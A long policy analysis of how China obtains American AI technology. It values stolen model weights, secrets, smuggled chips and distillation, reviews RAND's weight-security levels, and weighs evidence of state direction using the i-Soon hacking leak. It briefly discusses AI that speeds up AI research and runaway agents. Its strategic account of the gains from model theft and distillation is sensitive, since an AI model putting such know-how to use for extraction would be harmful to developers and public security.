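Chips are easier to value because they can be counted. Suppose a developer with 100,000 advanced chips gets another 50,000 through a smuggler and uses all of them for training. Its effective compute rises by half, which saves 4.4 months at *g* = 3, 2.7 months at *g* = 6 and 1.8 months at *g* = 16. A secret that doubled effective compute would save more time at each of these rates.

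But chips are more flexible than a secret, because a developer can also use them to run experiments, generate training data or serve customers. Gains from chips and secrets multiply. With 50 per cent more chips and a secret that doubles effective compute, a developer has three times as much effective compute and saves 7.4 months at *g* = 6.

Chips can work for years, but a given shipment matters less as the developer acquires more of them. If a company smuggles in 50,000 chips and later owns 500,000 others, the smuggled chips increase its total by only a tenth. Rented chips help just as much while the contract lasts, but an American rule can end that access, as a Commerce Department rule did for many Chinese customers in November 2026.

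Chip designs are worth much less in the short run to a country without leading-edge factories, but they might still help engineers improve the chips that China can make. If stolen ideas made Huawei's chips 30 per cent faster, a developer that used only those chips would save about 1.8 months at *g* = 6. But Huawei would first have to redesign and manufacture the chips, which usually takes years.

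The secrets Linwei Ding took from Google included software that joins thousands of chips into one machine. Such software could be useful much sooner than a chip design. Large training runs waste much of their chips' capacity. If better software raised the share that does useful work from 30 to 40 per cent, the developer would save nearly two months at *g* = 6 without buying more chips. The percentages in both examples are invented, but judging by them, this kind of software could be worth about as much as a good improvement in chip design and could help years earlier.

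### What a stolen model is worth, and for how long

Stolen weights give the thief a finished model, so their value depends on how much better that model is than the best one the thief could otherwise use. The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is a reasonable proxy for that difference, because Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It had earlier put the average at three months for 2023 to October 2025. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so a four-month lag should correspond to about 5 points. But Epoch AI measured the gap directly at 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11.

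The discrepancy arises mainly because Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months, or about 7 points at the usual rate. Eight points is therefore the better estimate of what a thief would have gained in early 2026, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

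That gain soon shrinks. A developer whose best model scores 150 might steal one that scores 158. If its own models improve by 14 points a year, the stolen model will be only 4.5 points better than its own best after three months, and no better after seven. By then the frontier will also have advanced by about 8 points, so the developer will be as far behind as it was before the theft.

The thief could slow this decline by training the stolen model further. It could also distil from the model without a provider closing its accounts, and it could read the full reasoning that American companies usually hide from customers. Further training and distillation would both take chips and engineers, and adapting to another company's design might take months. A thief that could keep stealing each new model would stay close to the frontier.

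The gap had narrowed somewhat by the middle of July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index, about 5 points below the leader at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3's score was close to the frontier's level in March. As Chinese models improve relative to American ones, Chinese developers have less to gain from stealing American weights.

### When the gap between public models misleads

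Public tests may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* compared them with private tests, whose questions developers have not seen, and found that the public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed by six to seven months on cyber capabilities. A spy service that wanted a model for hacking would therefore gain more from theft than the average gap across skills suggests.

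A larger error could come from unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. If an unreleased model were six months ahead of the best public models, a thief would gain about 15 points, or more than a year of progress. Nobody outside the companies can say how often such a lead exists.

The number of chips needed to run a stolen model depends on what the thief wants it for. The weights alone would fill the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips if they took up two terabytes, which is near the low end of Toner's estimate for a leading model. Dozens of chips would be enough for a small team of hackers or weapons researchers, and almost any government could get that many. A company that wanted to offer the model to millions of customers would need many thousands, and might have to divert them from training its next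 model. Stolen weights could therefore be more useful to an intelligence agency than to a commercial developer.

The estimate would be least accurate for a model that could speed up AI research itself, because the thief's gain might then grow with time. Suppose such a model raised the yearly improvement in the thief's methods from sixfold to twelvefold. After one year, the thief would have twice the effective compute it would have had otherwise, worth 4.6 months of progress at its old pace. After two years, it would have four times what it would have had otherwise, worth 9.3 months.

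Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a stronger version, in which AI systems improve the software behind AI, and the improved systems then do this faster. It argues that if such a loop is possible, AI could become extremely powerful very quickly despite a shortage of hardware. A thief with few chips would then gain enormously. The Chicago team's review suggests such a thief would gain less, because if the most important advances need large experiments, a stolen research model would soon run short of chips to test its ideas on.

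The victim would have the same model, an earlier start and probably more chips. Even if the loop worked, the thief might progress faster than before and still fall further behind. Toner says frontier companies increasingly use their own models, including unreleased ones, to automate their work. Public tests may therefore not cover the models with the most potential to accelerate research.

### How well developers protect their weights

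Most published work on theft concerns how to prevent it, not how much the thief would gain. The best-known study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organisation, called the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. According to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive helped to write the study, it identified 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights and considered attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. The study also defined five levels of security, from one that protects only against amateurs to one for a developer that a leading state has made a priority target.

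According to Toner's summary, the study concluded that frontier companies could make many security improvements immediately but would need large investments over several years to resist the most capable attackers. RAND has since published a follow-up on algorithmic insights.

The speaker in *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier laboratories were completing the second of the five levels and moving towards the third, with a few perhaps working on the fourth. The companies do not publish this information, so this is one person's estimate. If it is right, a capable state that made one laboratory its priority would have a fair chance of getting the weights.

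Work on the highest security level, SL5, has only recently become specific. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in May 2026, two years after RAND defined the level. It is meant to set requirements for AI data centres that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers.

### The kinds of taking side by side

In the table, E marks cells based mainly on published measurements or expert testimony, including simple calculations from them, and J marks those based mainly on judgement.

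| What the taker gets | Size of the gain | How long it lasts | What else it needs | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | About 8 index points, or 4–6 months (E); more for an unreleased model (J) | About 7 months at the frontier's pace (J) | Dozens of chips for one copy (E); thousands for a large public service (J) | Low in secret use, high once on sale (J) |
| Algorithmic secrets | 2–8 months for each doubling of effective compute (E); *k* for a typical secret unknown | Until others find or publish them (J) | Chips, data and engineers (E) | Very low (J) |
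| Training data | Possibly large, but unmeasured (J) | One or two generations of models (J) | A capable model and chips to train it (E) | Low, unless the thief advertises it (J) |
| Chip designs | Almost nothing at first, perhaps 2 months later (J) | Several years (J) | An advanced factory (E) | Low until a similar chip appears (J) |
| Chips | 2–4 months for half as many again (E) | Several years, with a shrinking share of the total (J) | Power, a data centre and engineers (J) | Moderate: they cross borders and fill buildings (J) |
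| Distilled outputs | Large for some small models (E); unmeasured at the frontier | Until the next frontier model (J) | A capable model and chips to train it (E) | High to the provider, which holds the records (E) |

The months in different rows are not fully comparable, because those for chips and secrets depend on *g*, while the lag for weights comes from comparing finished models. The most important cells for secrets and distillation contain no number.

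Chips are probably the most dependable gain for a commercial developer, because it needs them to use anything else on the list. Weights may offer the largest single jump in capability, but a company that sold a stolen model would risk exposure, and most of the benefit would be gone within a year. Distillation may bring less each time, but a developer can repeat it with every new American model without needing a spy.

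An intelligence agency can help most by stealing what companies can't easily get themselves, such as weights and closely held secrets. Whether those would be worth the risk depends on what the state wants them for. A government that mainly wants cheap AI in its factories gains little from stealing a model that its own companies will match in seven months. But a government that expects the first developer of much more powerful AI to gain a lasting advantage might consider those seven months decisive.

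## What Chinese leaders want from advanced AI

Specialists outside China disagree about what its leaders want AI for, and read the same speeches and plans in three main ways.

Some think Beijing is racing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or for something beyond it. Jacob Helberg, then a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, told Reuters in November 2024 that China was racing towards AGI. The commission had just proposed an American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Williams comes close to this view in *China’s theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen*, an opinion piece for The Spectator. He writes that Xi is determined to win a race that will define the balance of global power. But he never mentions AGI, and a country can want to lead in AI without expecting machines to outthink people.

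Others think Beijing mainly wants AI spread through the economy and is content to follow the American frontier closely. This is the view of Kyle Chan, the Brookings scholar who told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese leaders want to put AI to use. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* supports this view, finding that Beijing puts broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier innovation, though that wording still allows for a good deal of frontier work.

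Other analysts think China's leaders put self-reliance first and want to keep the option of pursuing AGI later. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society, thinks the government is trying to build chips, software and data systems that foreigners cannot cut off. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the Berlin institute MERICS, says leaders want both self-reliance and wide adoption of AI. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer on Chinese technology, says Beijing treats AGI as worth researching without staking the country's future on it.

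### Xi's speech to the Politburo

The main text for Xi's own views is Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the state news agency's summary of a study session in April 2025. In a translation from Georgetown University, Xi explained what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI", which sounds more like a race than the "gain the advantage" used by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics. The Chinese word, *youshi*, is the everyday word for an advantage, which a country can have in factory robots as well as in frontier models.

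Xi's slogans for the session suggest the opposite. He told officials to "persist in being self-reliant" and to be "strongly oriented toward applications". He wanted China to master high-end chips and basic software and make the whole system "autonomously controllable". He also told the Politburo to face "disparities" head-on, conceding that China was behind in some respects. The summary does not mention AGI.

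In his speech, Xi listed the tools that officials should use, including tax policy, government purchasing and intellectual-property rules, and asked for systems to monitor AI risks and respond to emergencies. He set no budget or deadline. Ministries have to turn the priorities in a speech like this into plans.

### The AI Plus plan of August 2025

*Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a plan issued by China's cabinet, the State Council, calls for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Under the plan, China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and foreign cooperation.

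The State Council's targets are the best documentary evidence for the view that Chinese leaders mainly want AI to be widely adopted, because they measure how widely people use AI rather than how capable the best model is. But the targets are loosely defined. The State Council does not specify whether it means 70 per cent of people, firms or devices, so officials might get much of the way to the target by counting new phones.

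One section of the plan supports the underlying technology, including AI chips, very large computing clusters and "multi-path technology exploration", which means trying several ways of building models. The plan also backs open-source AI and encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to it. The part most relevant to distillation is its support for "synthetic data technologies". Synthetic data is data that a model produces, and distillation is one way to get it. The State Council does not say whose models should produce the data, and elsewhere in the plan it asks for stronger protection of intellectual property.

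The cabinet promises to "intensify financial and government fiscal support" but gives no figure. It also wants tighter evaluation of state investments in AI, which suggests some worry about waste.

### General AI in the Five-Year Plan

The National People's Congress adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, on 12 March 2026. In *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of specialists' responses from Stanford's DigiChina project, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan.

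Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) reports that the draft 15th Five-Year Plan called on China to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A Politburo meeting in April 2023 had already told officials to attach importance to the technology.

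Costigan reads the line as modest. The Chinese term translates as "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a versatile tool more than a humanlike mind. The government's annual work report, submitted on the same day as the draft plan, did not mention AGI. She infers that leaders see AGI as a goal for later years and want practical uses in the meantime.

She says the line about exploring pathways is as close as the plan gets to AGI, but another passage goes a little further. In a list of brain-science projects, planners propose to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", which is stronger wording than "explore". But the list also includes treatments for brain diseases, and brain-inspired research is a different route from the large language models that American laboratories have bet on. Supporters of the race reading can quote this second line, but it hardly amounts to a programme.

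The plan pledges "extraordinary measures" for chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI appears in the next passage, among frontier fields where planners want faster breakthroughs, although MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports the pledge as one to make China a leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Beijing thus reserves its strongest promise mostly for products that foreign governments can withhold, which is good evidence for the view that its leaders seek self-reliance.

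The plan commits the state to expanding national computing hubs, buying and leasing computing services, and studying whether very large AI clusters are feasible. Its chapters on AI give no budget. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous weapons. An army can want better AI for drones and intelligence analysis even if nobody expects AGI.

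Specialists disagree even about the plan's tone. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, calls the tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Triolo thinks AI has become "the organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation. Chorzempa points to military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions" and finds striking similarities to the Trump administration's AI plan, which seeks unchallenged dominance.

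Part of this disagreement comes from treating the use of AI and the development of the most capable systems as one question. Chinese planners strongly emphasize putting AI into factories and hospitals, but say very little about what the most capable systems might become. The remaining dispute is over why they say so little. Costigan attributes it to prudence, but a reader who already suspected a race could think the planners were deliberately keeping quiet about it.

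### What leaders said in 2026

Xi himself has used grander language. Tom's Hardware (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that on 20 January he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the industrial revolution. In July, he asked an international conference in Shanghai how people should "get along with thinking machines" and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). These questions suggest that he sees AI as more than another factory tool, although he was speaking to foreign guests about global governance, an occasion that suits grand questions.

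The premier, Li Qiang, has spoken in more practical terms. In February he called for "large-scale and commercial applications", according to the State Council's account of a study session. In November he told the Wuzhen summit that humans must remain in control of intelligent machines and warned against a "digital iron curtain", according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026).

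At a separate CCP Politburo session on future industries, Xi asked officials to "pursue steady progress". This is a stock phrase in Chinese economic policy, so it is only weak evidence that China is not racing to develop advanced AI.

### Money and computing power

The published spending figures are large but hard to interpret. The Greek site Enikos, citing the New York Times, reports an estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages under $8 billion a year, while private investors in the United States put in $285 billion in 2025 alone. The average understates recent spending, which has grown, and in 2025 the Chinese government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions of dollars more. But none of these totals separates spending on frontier models, where a race for AGI would mainly show up, from spending on robots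 or hospital software.

The same report describes a technology park near Beijing where the city gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. If that is the total, it would not pay for one frontier training run. When Xi visited in February, he praised China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. But so far the state seems to be distributing computing power widely. China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) reports that the official in charge of the largest state-owned companies told them to become key providers of computing infrastructure and to promote AI across industries.

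Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks the chip shortage explains much of this. She told DigiChina that planners want to pool the country's computing power, send work to underused data centres and stop local officials from building wasteful ones. Pooling suits a government that wants many firms to use AI. It might also help the state redirect computing power if its priorities changed, but a large training run works best on chips in one place. A completed giant cluster reserved for one or two developers would be much better evidence of a race than a national network or a feasibility study.

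### How the state treats its leading companies

Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, argues that the state makes it profitable for companies to do what it wants, rather than directing them to build particular models or adopt particular chips. For example, the finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and some data centres get cheap electricity if they use Chinese processors.

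Williams describes more forceful intervention. He attributes DeepSeek's failed attempt to train V4 on Huawei's chips to party pressure, which he says delayed the model. If he is right, officials slowed the country's best-known developer to promote domestic chips, which a government in a close race for AGI would be reluctant to do. But they evidently let DeepSeek return to Nvidia's chips, so they were not willing to give up the model altogether.

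The clearest case of direct intervention came in the spring of 2026, when Beijing blocked Meta's agreed $2 billion purchase of Manus. The company makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as planning a trip or analysing shares. It was founded in China but had moved its headquarters to Singapore, and its staff had already moved into Meta's office there when the deal was blocked. According to Williams, the authorities did not say which law the sale would break, and they prevented the two founders from leaving China. Han Shen Lin, a consultant in Shanghai, told Reuters that Beijing had drawn "a bright red line" against selling Chinese AI talent and technology to American companies.

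The decision is not proof that Beijing is racing, because Manus did not build frontier models. One of its founders said in 2025 that its agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Beijing was therefore protecting engineers and a product, and setting a precedent. Other Chinese start-ups had also moved to Singapore to look less Chinese, and Beijing was warning them that moving would not free them from its control. The goal of self-reliance best explains the decision. A race could also explain it, since any competitor wants to keep its engineers. The goal of adoption alone explains it less well, because Chinese factories could still have used other companies' agents if Manus had an American owner.

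Beijing has been similarly selective about foreign chips, reportedly turning away a weaker Nvidia chip but accepting the H200. When Washington tightened access in November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Beijing seems to want to choose for itself which foreign chips China depends on, and for how long. Its choices suggest that it values both speed and independence, since it turned down some computing power it could have had but still accepted the H200.

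History offers some support for the self-reliance reading. Hindustan Times' *Xi-Trump meeting*, drawing on Fortune, notes that China developed its own nuclear and missile capabilities after the Soviet Union withdrew its experts, and later built its own satellite navigation system and space station. In each case, China responded to dependence or exclusion by building its own version. But nuclear weapons also brought strategic power, so a drive for self-reliance does not imply modest aims.

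### One dialogue, two names

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks between their governments on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. They settled the arrangement during Xi's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "artificial intelligence" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

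Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, but said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Two days later, its spokesman still called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

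The two governments' different terms for AI are poor evidence that Washington is thinking about superhuman machines and Beijing is not. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a replacement for "artificial intelligence" in general, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* calls Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, an "SI platform". Beijing may have kept its own term because it doubts that superintelligence is near, or because it did not want to adopt Trump's slogan.

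The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists out-of-control agents, hacking and biological weapons among the worries the two countries share. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Chinese officials therefore take some dangers of advanced AI seriously enough to discuss them with a rival. But a government racing for AGI would also have a reason to hold such talks, because it would want a way to explain that a runaway agent was not a deliberate attack.

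Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China remains close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Chan thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Beijing's response to a proposed limit on training very large models would reveal more about its aims than its agreement to talk does.

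### How the aims change what is worth taking

A simple comparison shows why the three readings matter. Suppose a theft has a probability *p* of succeeding and would then be worth *B* to the state, while it has a probability *q* of exposure, which would cost *C* in sanctions and lost trade. The theft is worthwhile if

*pB* > *qC*

If *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.6, theft is worthwhile only if the prize, *B*, is more than twice as large as the harm from exposure. Interpretations of what Chinese leaders want differ mostly over the size of *B*. It is small if leaders mainly want wide adoption of AI, but it could outweigh almost any sanction if they are racing to build AGI.

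The table gives a judgement of how much the state would want each kind of taking under each reading.

| Kind of taking | Race for AGI | Wide adoption | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very high, above all for unreleased models | Low, since Chinese open models are close behind | Moderate: China would control its copy, but the copy would age |
| Algorithmic secrets | Very high | Low to moderate | High: Chinese developers could build the next model themselves |
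| Distilled outputs | Moderate: useful for catching up | High: cheap and good enough | Low as a lasting policy, acceptable as a stopgap |
| Diverted chips | Very high | High, to serve many users | High until Chinese chips improve |
| Chip designs | Low if the race is short | Low | Very high |

Diverted chips are valuable whatever Chinese leaders want from AI, so even large-scale smuggling is weak evidence of their aims. Distillation is not much better evidence. It fits the goal of widespread adoption best, because developers can use it to make cheap models that are good enough for most offices and factories. But a country in an AI race would also want it, at least until it caught up with the leading country.

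The goal of self-reliance mainly gives China a reason to avoid distillation, which would keep it dependent on foreign models. A stolen chip design or training method helps China manage without foreigners, and the Chinese state has stolen technology before in order to make things at home, as with Yanjun Xu's spying on aviation companies. Self-reliance also lowers *C* over time, because China has less to fear from an American ban as its own chips improve.

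Different parts of the state may also want different things. An intelligence service could want the weights of a model that is good at hacking even if the cabinet cares mostly about factories, and the army has its own plans for autonomous weapons. Companies may not share the leadership's priorities either. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI. A developer with that ambition has its own reasons to want the outputs of American models and the secrets of American developers, even if Beijing is not racing to build AGI.

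## Why intent is hard to read, and what evidence would show it

Chinese companies have their own reasons to take American technology, so their conduct alone cannot show what their government wants. American officials had the same problem when they tried to work out who was behind Chinese hacking. Two episodes from those years are especially useful for judging AI cases. One is a large leak from a company that hacked for the state, and the other is a promise Xi himself made to an American president.

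### What stands in the way

China's leaders decide in private, and outsiders usually see only the results. In September 2015 Xi promised Barack Obama that China would not hack companies to steal their trade secrets for commercial advantage. About two months later he chaired a three-day forum on reforming the army, and the Chinese press reported a reorganisation and a cut of 300,000 soldiers. Mattis (2015), in *Three Scenarios for Understanding Changing PLA Activity in Cyberspace*, tried to work out what this meant for the army's hackers and, as his title suggests, had to offer several possibilities. Xi presumably told his services what his promise required of them, but no record of those instructions is public.

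The leadership also sets broad goals and leaves ministries, provinces and companies to compete over how to meet them, so a local body may act abroad without any decision in Beijing. The Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* says the national police do most of their work through provincial and local bureaus. Agents of some bureaus have set up unauthorised "police stations" in foreign countries to watch people from their home provinces. The bureaus seem to deal with hacking contractors in the same way. If a city police bureau hired a contractor to copy an AI company's files, a state body would have directed the theft, even though Xi might not have known about it.

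Official statements are weak evidence when a government risks nothing by making them. In February 2024 someone leaked the files of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. A government spokesperson said that Beijing had "no links" to the reported activities and that China prosecutes all cyberattacks. Yet i-Soon's own website named the national police ministry as a customer, according to *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering*, a study by the French security company HarfangLab. Beijing would probably have issued the same denial whether or not it was true, so it should not change anyone's mind.

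Hackers often behave the same way whether they work for the state or for themselves. Yin Kecheng, whom American prosecutors have charged with years of hacking, told an associate in 2013 that he wanted to "mess with the American military". According to Courthouse News, he hoped to earn enough to buy a car. Someone who saw only the intrusion would naturally have suspected an order from the Chinese army. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2020) of other Chinese hackers alleges that they worked both for the benefit of the Ministry of State Security and for personal gain. Distillation has the same ambiguity, because a request for Claude's help with a coding task looks the same to Anthropic whether a ministry or a product manager thought of it.

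Many accusers have interests of their own, and governments keep much of their best evidence secret. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a provider recognise its model's output. Finding one in a Chinese model would be good evidence that the developer had trained on American models' answers, but it would not show who had told the developer to do so. But Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions the same week, and outsiders would need to see the test before relying on his claim.

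There are good reasons for such secrecy. A former employee of CSIS, Canada's intelligence service, declined to explain how one finds out who is doing what, saying that methods should never be discussed (openparliament.ca, 2021). Jost (2023), a scholar who once served in American military intelligence, told Congress that some of the most detailed reporting on Chinese operations remains classified. The public therefore cannot tell whether a case based on secret evidence is strong or weak.

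Analysts also tend to assume that the other side reasons as they do. Toner notes that the heads of leading American AI companies expect artificial general intelligence within about two to five years and plan to build systems far smarter than people after that. An American who accepts this forecast may take for granted that Beijing is racing to build the same systems, though specialists disagree about whether it is. A Chinese official used to companies that obey the state might make the same mistake and assume that Anthropic accused Moonshot because Washington told it to.

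### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. For each hypothesis *H* and a piece of evidence *E*,

new probability of *H* = (old probability of *H* × probability of *E* if *H* is true) / *S*

where *S* is the sum of the products in the brackets for all the hypotheses. Dividing by *S* makes the new probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

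Suppose the Chinese state either directs unauthorised distillation, tolerates it or is unaware of it, and an analyst starts by giving these possibilities probabilities of 10, 60 and 30 per cent. She then learns that several Chinese companies distil in similar ways. She thinks such similarity would be slightly more likely if a ministry had instructed them all, but quite likely anyway, because they could have bought access from the same resellers. Later, investigators find a document in which a ministry orders a company to extract certain skills from an American model, and experts judge it to be genuine. All the numbers in the table are invented.

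| | Direction | Tolerance | Unawareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of seeing similar methods | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability after similar methods | 12.5% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Chance of finding the document | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Probability after the document | 91% | 9% | under 1% |

For the first step, the products are 0.06, 0.30 and 0.12, which add up to 0.48. Dividing 0.06 by 0.48 gives a 12.5 per cent probability of direction, so the similar methods have hardly changed her view. The document raises that probability to about 91 per cent. The small chances in the other two columns allow for an office that acted against its government's general policy, or for experts who misread what they found.

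The document was unlikely to turn up even if the state was directing the companies, since ministries hide such papers. It is still strong evidence, because the strength of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than the other. The document was 50 times as likely under direction as under tolerance, whereas the similar methods were only 1.2 times as likely. The analyst would need 22 independent pieces of evidence as weak as the similar methods to match the document, and the real pieces are not independent, because one reseller can account for several of them.

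If investigators searched for a document and found none, the probability that the state directed the theft would fall only from 12.5 to 12 per cent. A lack of public proof is therefore weak evidence that the state is uninvolved.

The possibility of forgery makes the document much weaker evidence, so checking where it came from can be as valuable as finding it. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that a convincing fake would appear whichever hypothesis is true, the document raises the probability of direction only to about 44 per cent, because it is then somewhat more likely to be fake than genuine.

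Initial estimates matter too, but less once strong evidence arrives. A second analyst who began with 50 per cent on direction, 40 on tolerance and 10 on unawareness would reach 56 per cent on direction after learning of the similar methods, far above the first analyst's 12.5. After seeing the document, the second analyst would be at 99 per cent and the first at 91. Much of the present disagreement about Beijing may exist because people began with different expectations and the evidence is too weak to bring them together.

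### i-Soon, which often hacked first and looked for a buyer later

On 16 February 2024 an anonymous user posted a large collection of internal documents from i-Soon, including chat logs and sales brochures, on GitHub. The company had about 70 employees and sold hacking tools and stolen data, mostly to Chinese police and security bureaus. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) reports that i-Soon held the highest secrecy clearance available to a private company.

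Some customers gave i-Soon targets. HarfangLab found that in several other cases, i-Soon broke in first and then took a few documents to officials as samples, hoping they would buy the rest. Some conversations suggest that i-Soon secretly kept access to networks in case a customer appeared later.

The chat logs also contain a hint of central government support. Staff at i-Soon discussed software weaknesses that hackers had found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. They expected the police ministry to pass these weaknesses to a few strong provinces, and hoped to get them from those provinces. If the ministry did this, it gave material support to hacking without having to choose any victims.

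SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon*, an early analysis, described the authenticity of the leaked files as undecided. Researchers later matched internet addresses in the files to known hacking campaigns, and two i-Soon employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating how the files leaked. HarfangLab saw no sign of tampering but could not exclude it, and warned that salespeople may have exaggerated. Nobody has identified the leaker, though HarfangLab's analyst guessed, without firm evidence, that it was a foreign hacking group. A foreign intelligence service could mislead people even with genuine files by leaving some out.

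On 5 March 2025 the US Justice Department (2025) announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, including eight i-Soon employees and two police officers. It alleged that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the police and the Ministry of State Security, and billed them about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked. Hackers often sold what they had stolen to someone else when the government did not want it.

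The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Wu Haibo* (2024), the indictment in the i-Soon case, contains a clear example of state direction. Wang Liyu, a police officer in Chengdu, allegedly told i-Soon to attack the website of a New York newspaper that opposes the Communist Party, and in December 2016 the company knocked it offline. Prosecutors name the officer, the target and the month, while no public evidence about distillation is as specific.

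According to the same indictment, i-Soon employees broke into about 200 email accounts at an American religious organisation on the company's own initiative, then offered access to the security agencies, which led to "further interest and direction from at least one such entity". A contract dated after that offer would have shown that an agency directed the later hacking, but an investigator who found only the contract could easily have concluded that the agency had ordered the original break-in too.

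Even the prosecutors' publicity blurs the difference between state-directed and independent hacking. The headline of the Justice Department's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* says i-Soon was "Hacking at the Direction of the Chinese Government", but the text says it carried out some hacks on its own initiative. These are still allegations, and a trial is unlikely because the defendants are at large.

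Neither the leak nor the charges show i-Soon stealing from an AI developer. Its customers mostly wanted the emails of dissidents, ministries and religious groups. But the case does show that officials may need to say little to prompt a theft, because some contractors will go after an American laboratory's secrets without an order if they expect security bureaus to pay for them. According to the indictment, i-Soon's hacking began in about 2016, eight years before the leak. The American agencies say Chinese distillation campaigns had begun by late 2024, so the absence of a similar leak by the end of 2026 is not surprising under any of the hypotheses.

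### What followed the promise of 2015

In September 2015, Obama and Xi each promised that his government would not "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking. The ban applied only where the intent was to give companies a competitive advantage, according to The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*. It still allowed spying for the armed forces, and a government that did not know what its hackers were doing was not breaking its promise. The wording also made the promise hard to check, because an intruder who copies a jet engine design leaves the same traces whether he wants it for an air force or an airliner.

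*Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, is the main study of what followed. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. It counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). These figures are more believable because a security company normally has more to gain from reporting that attacks are rising.

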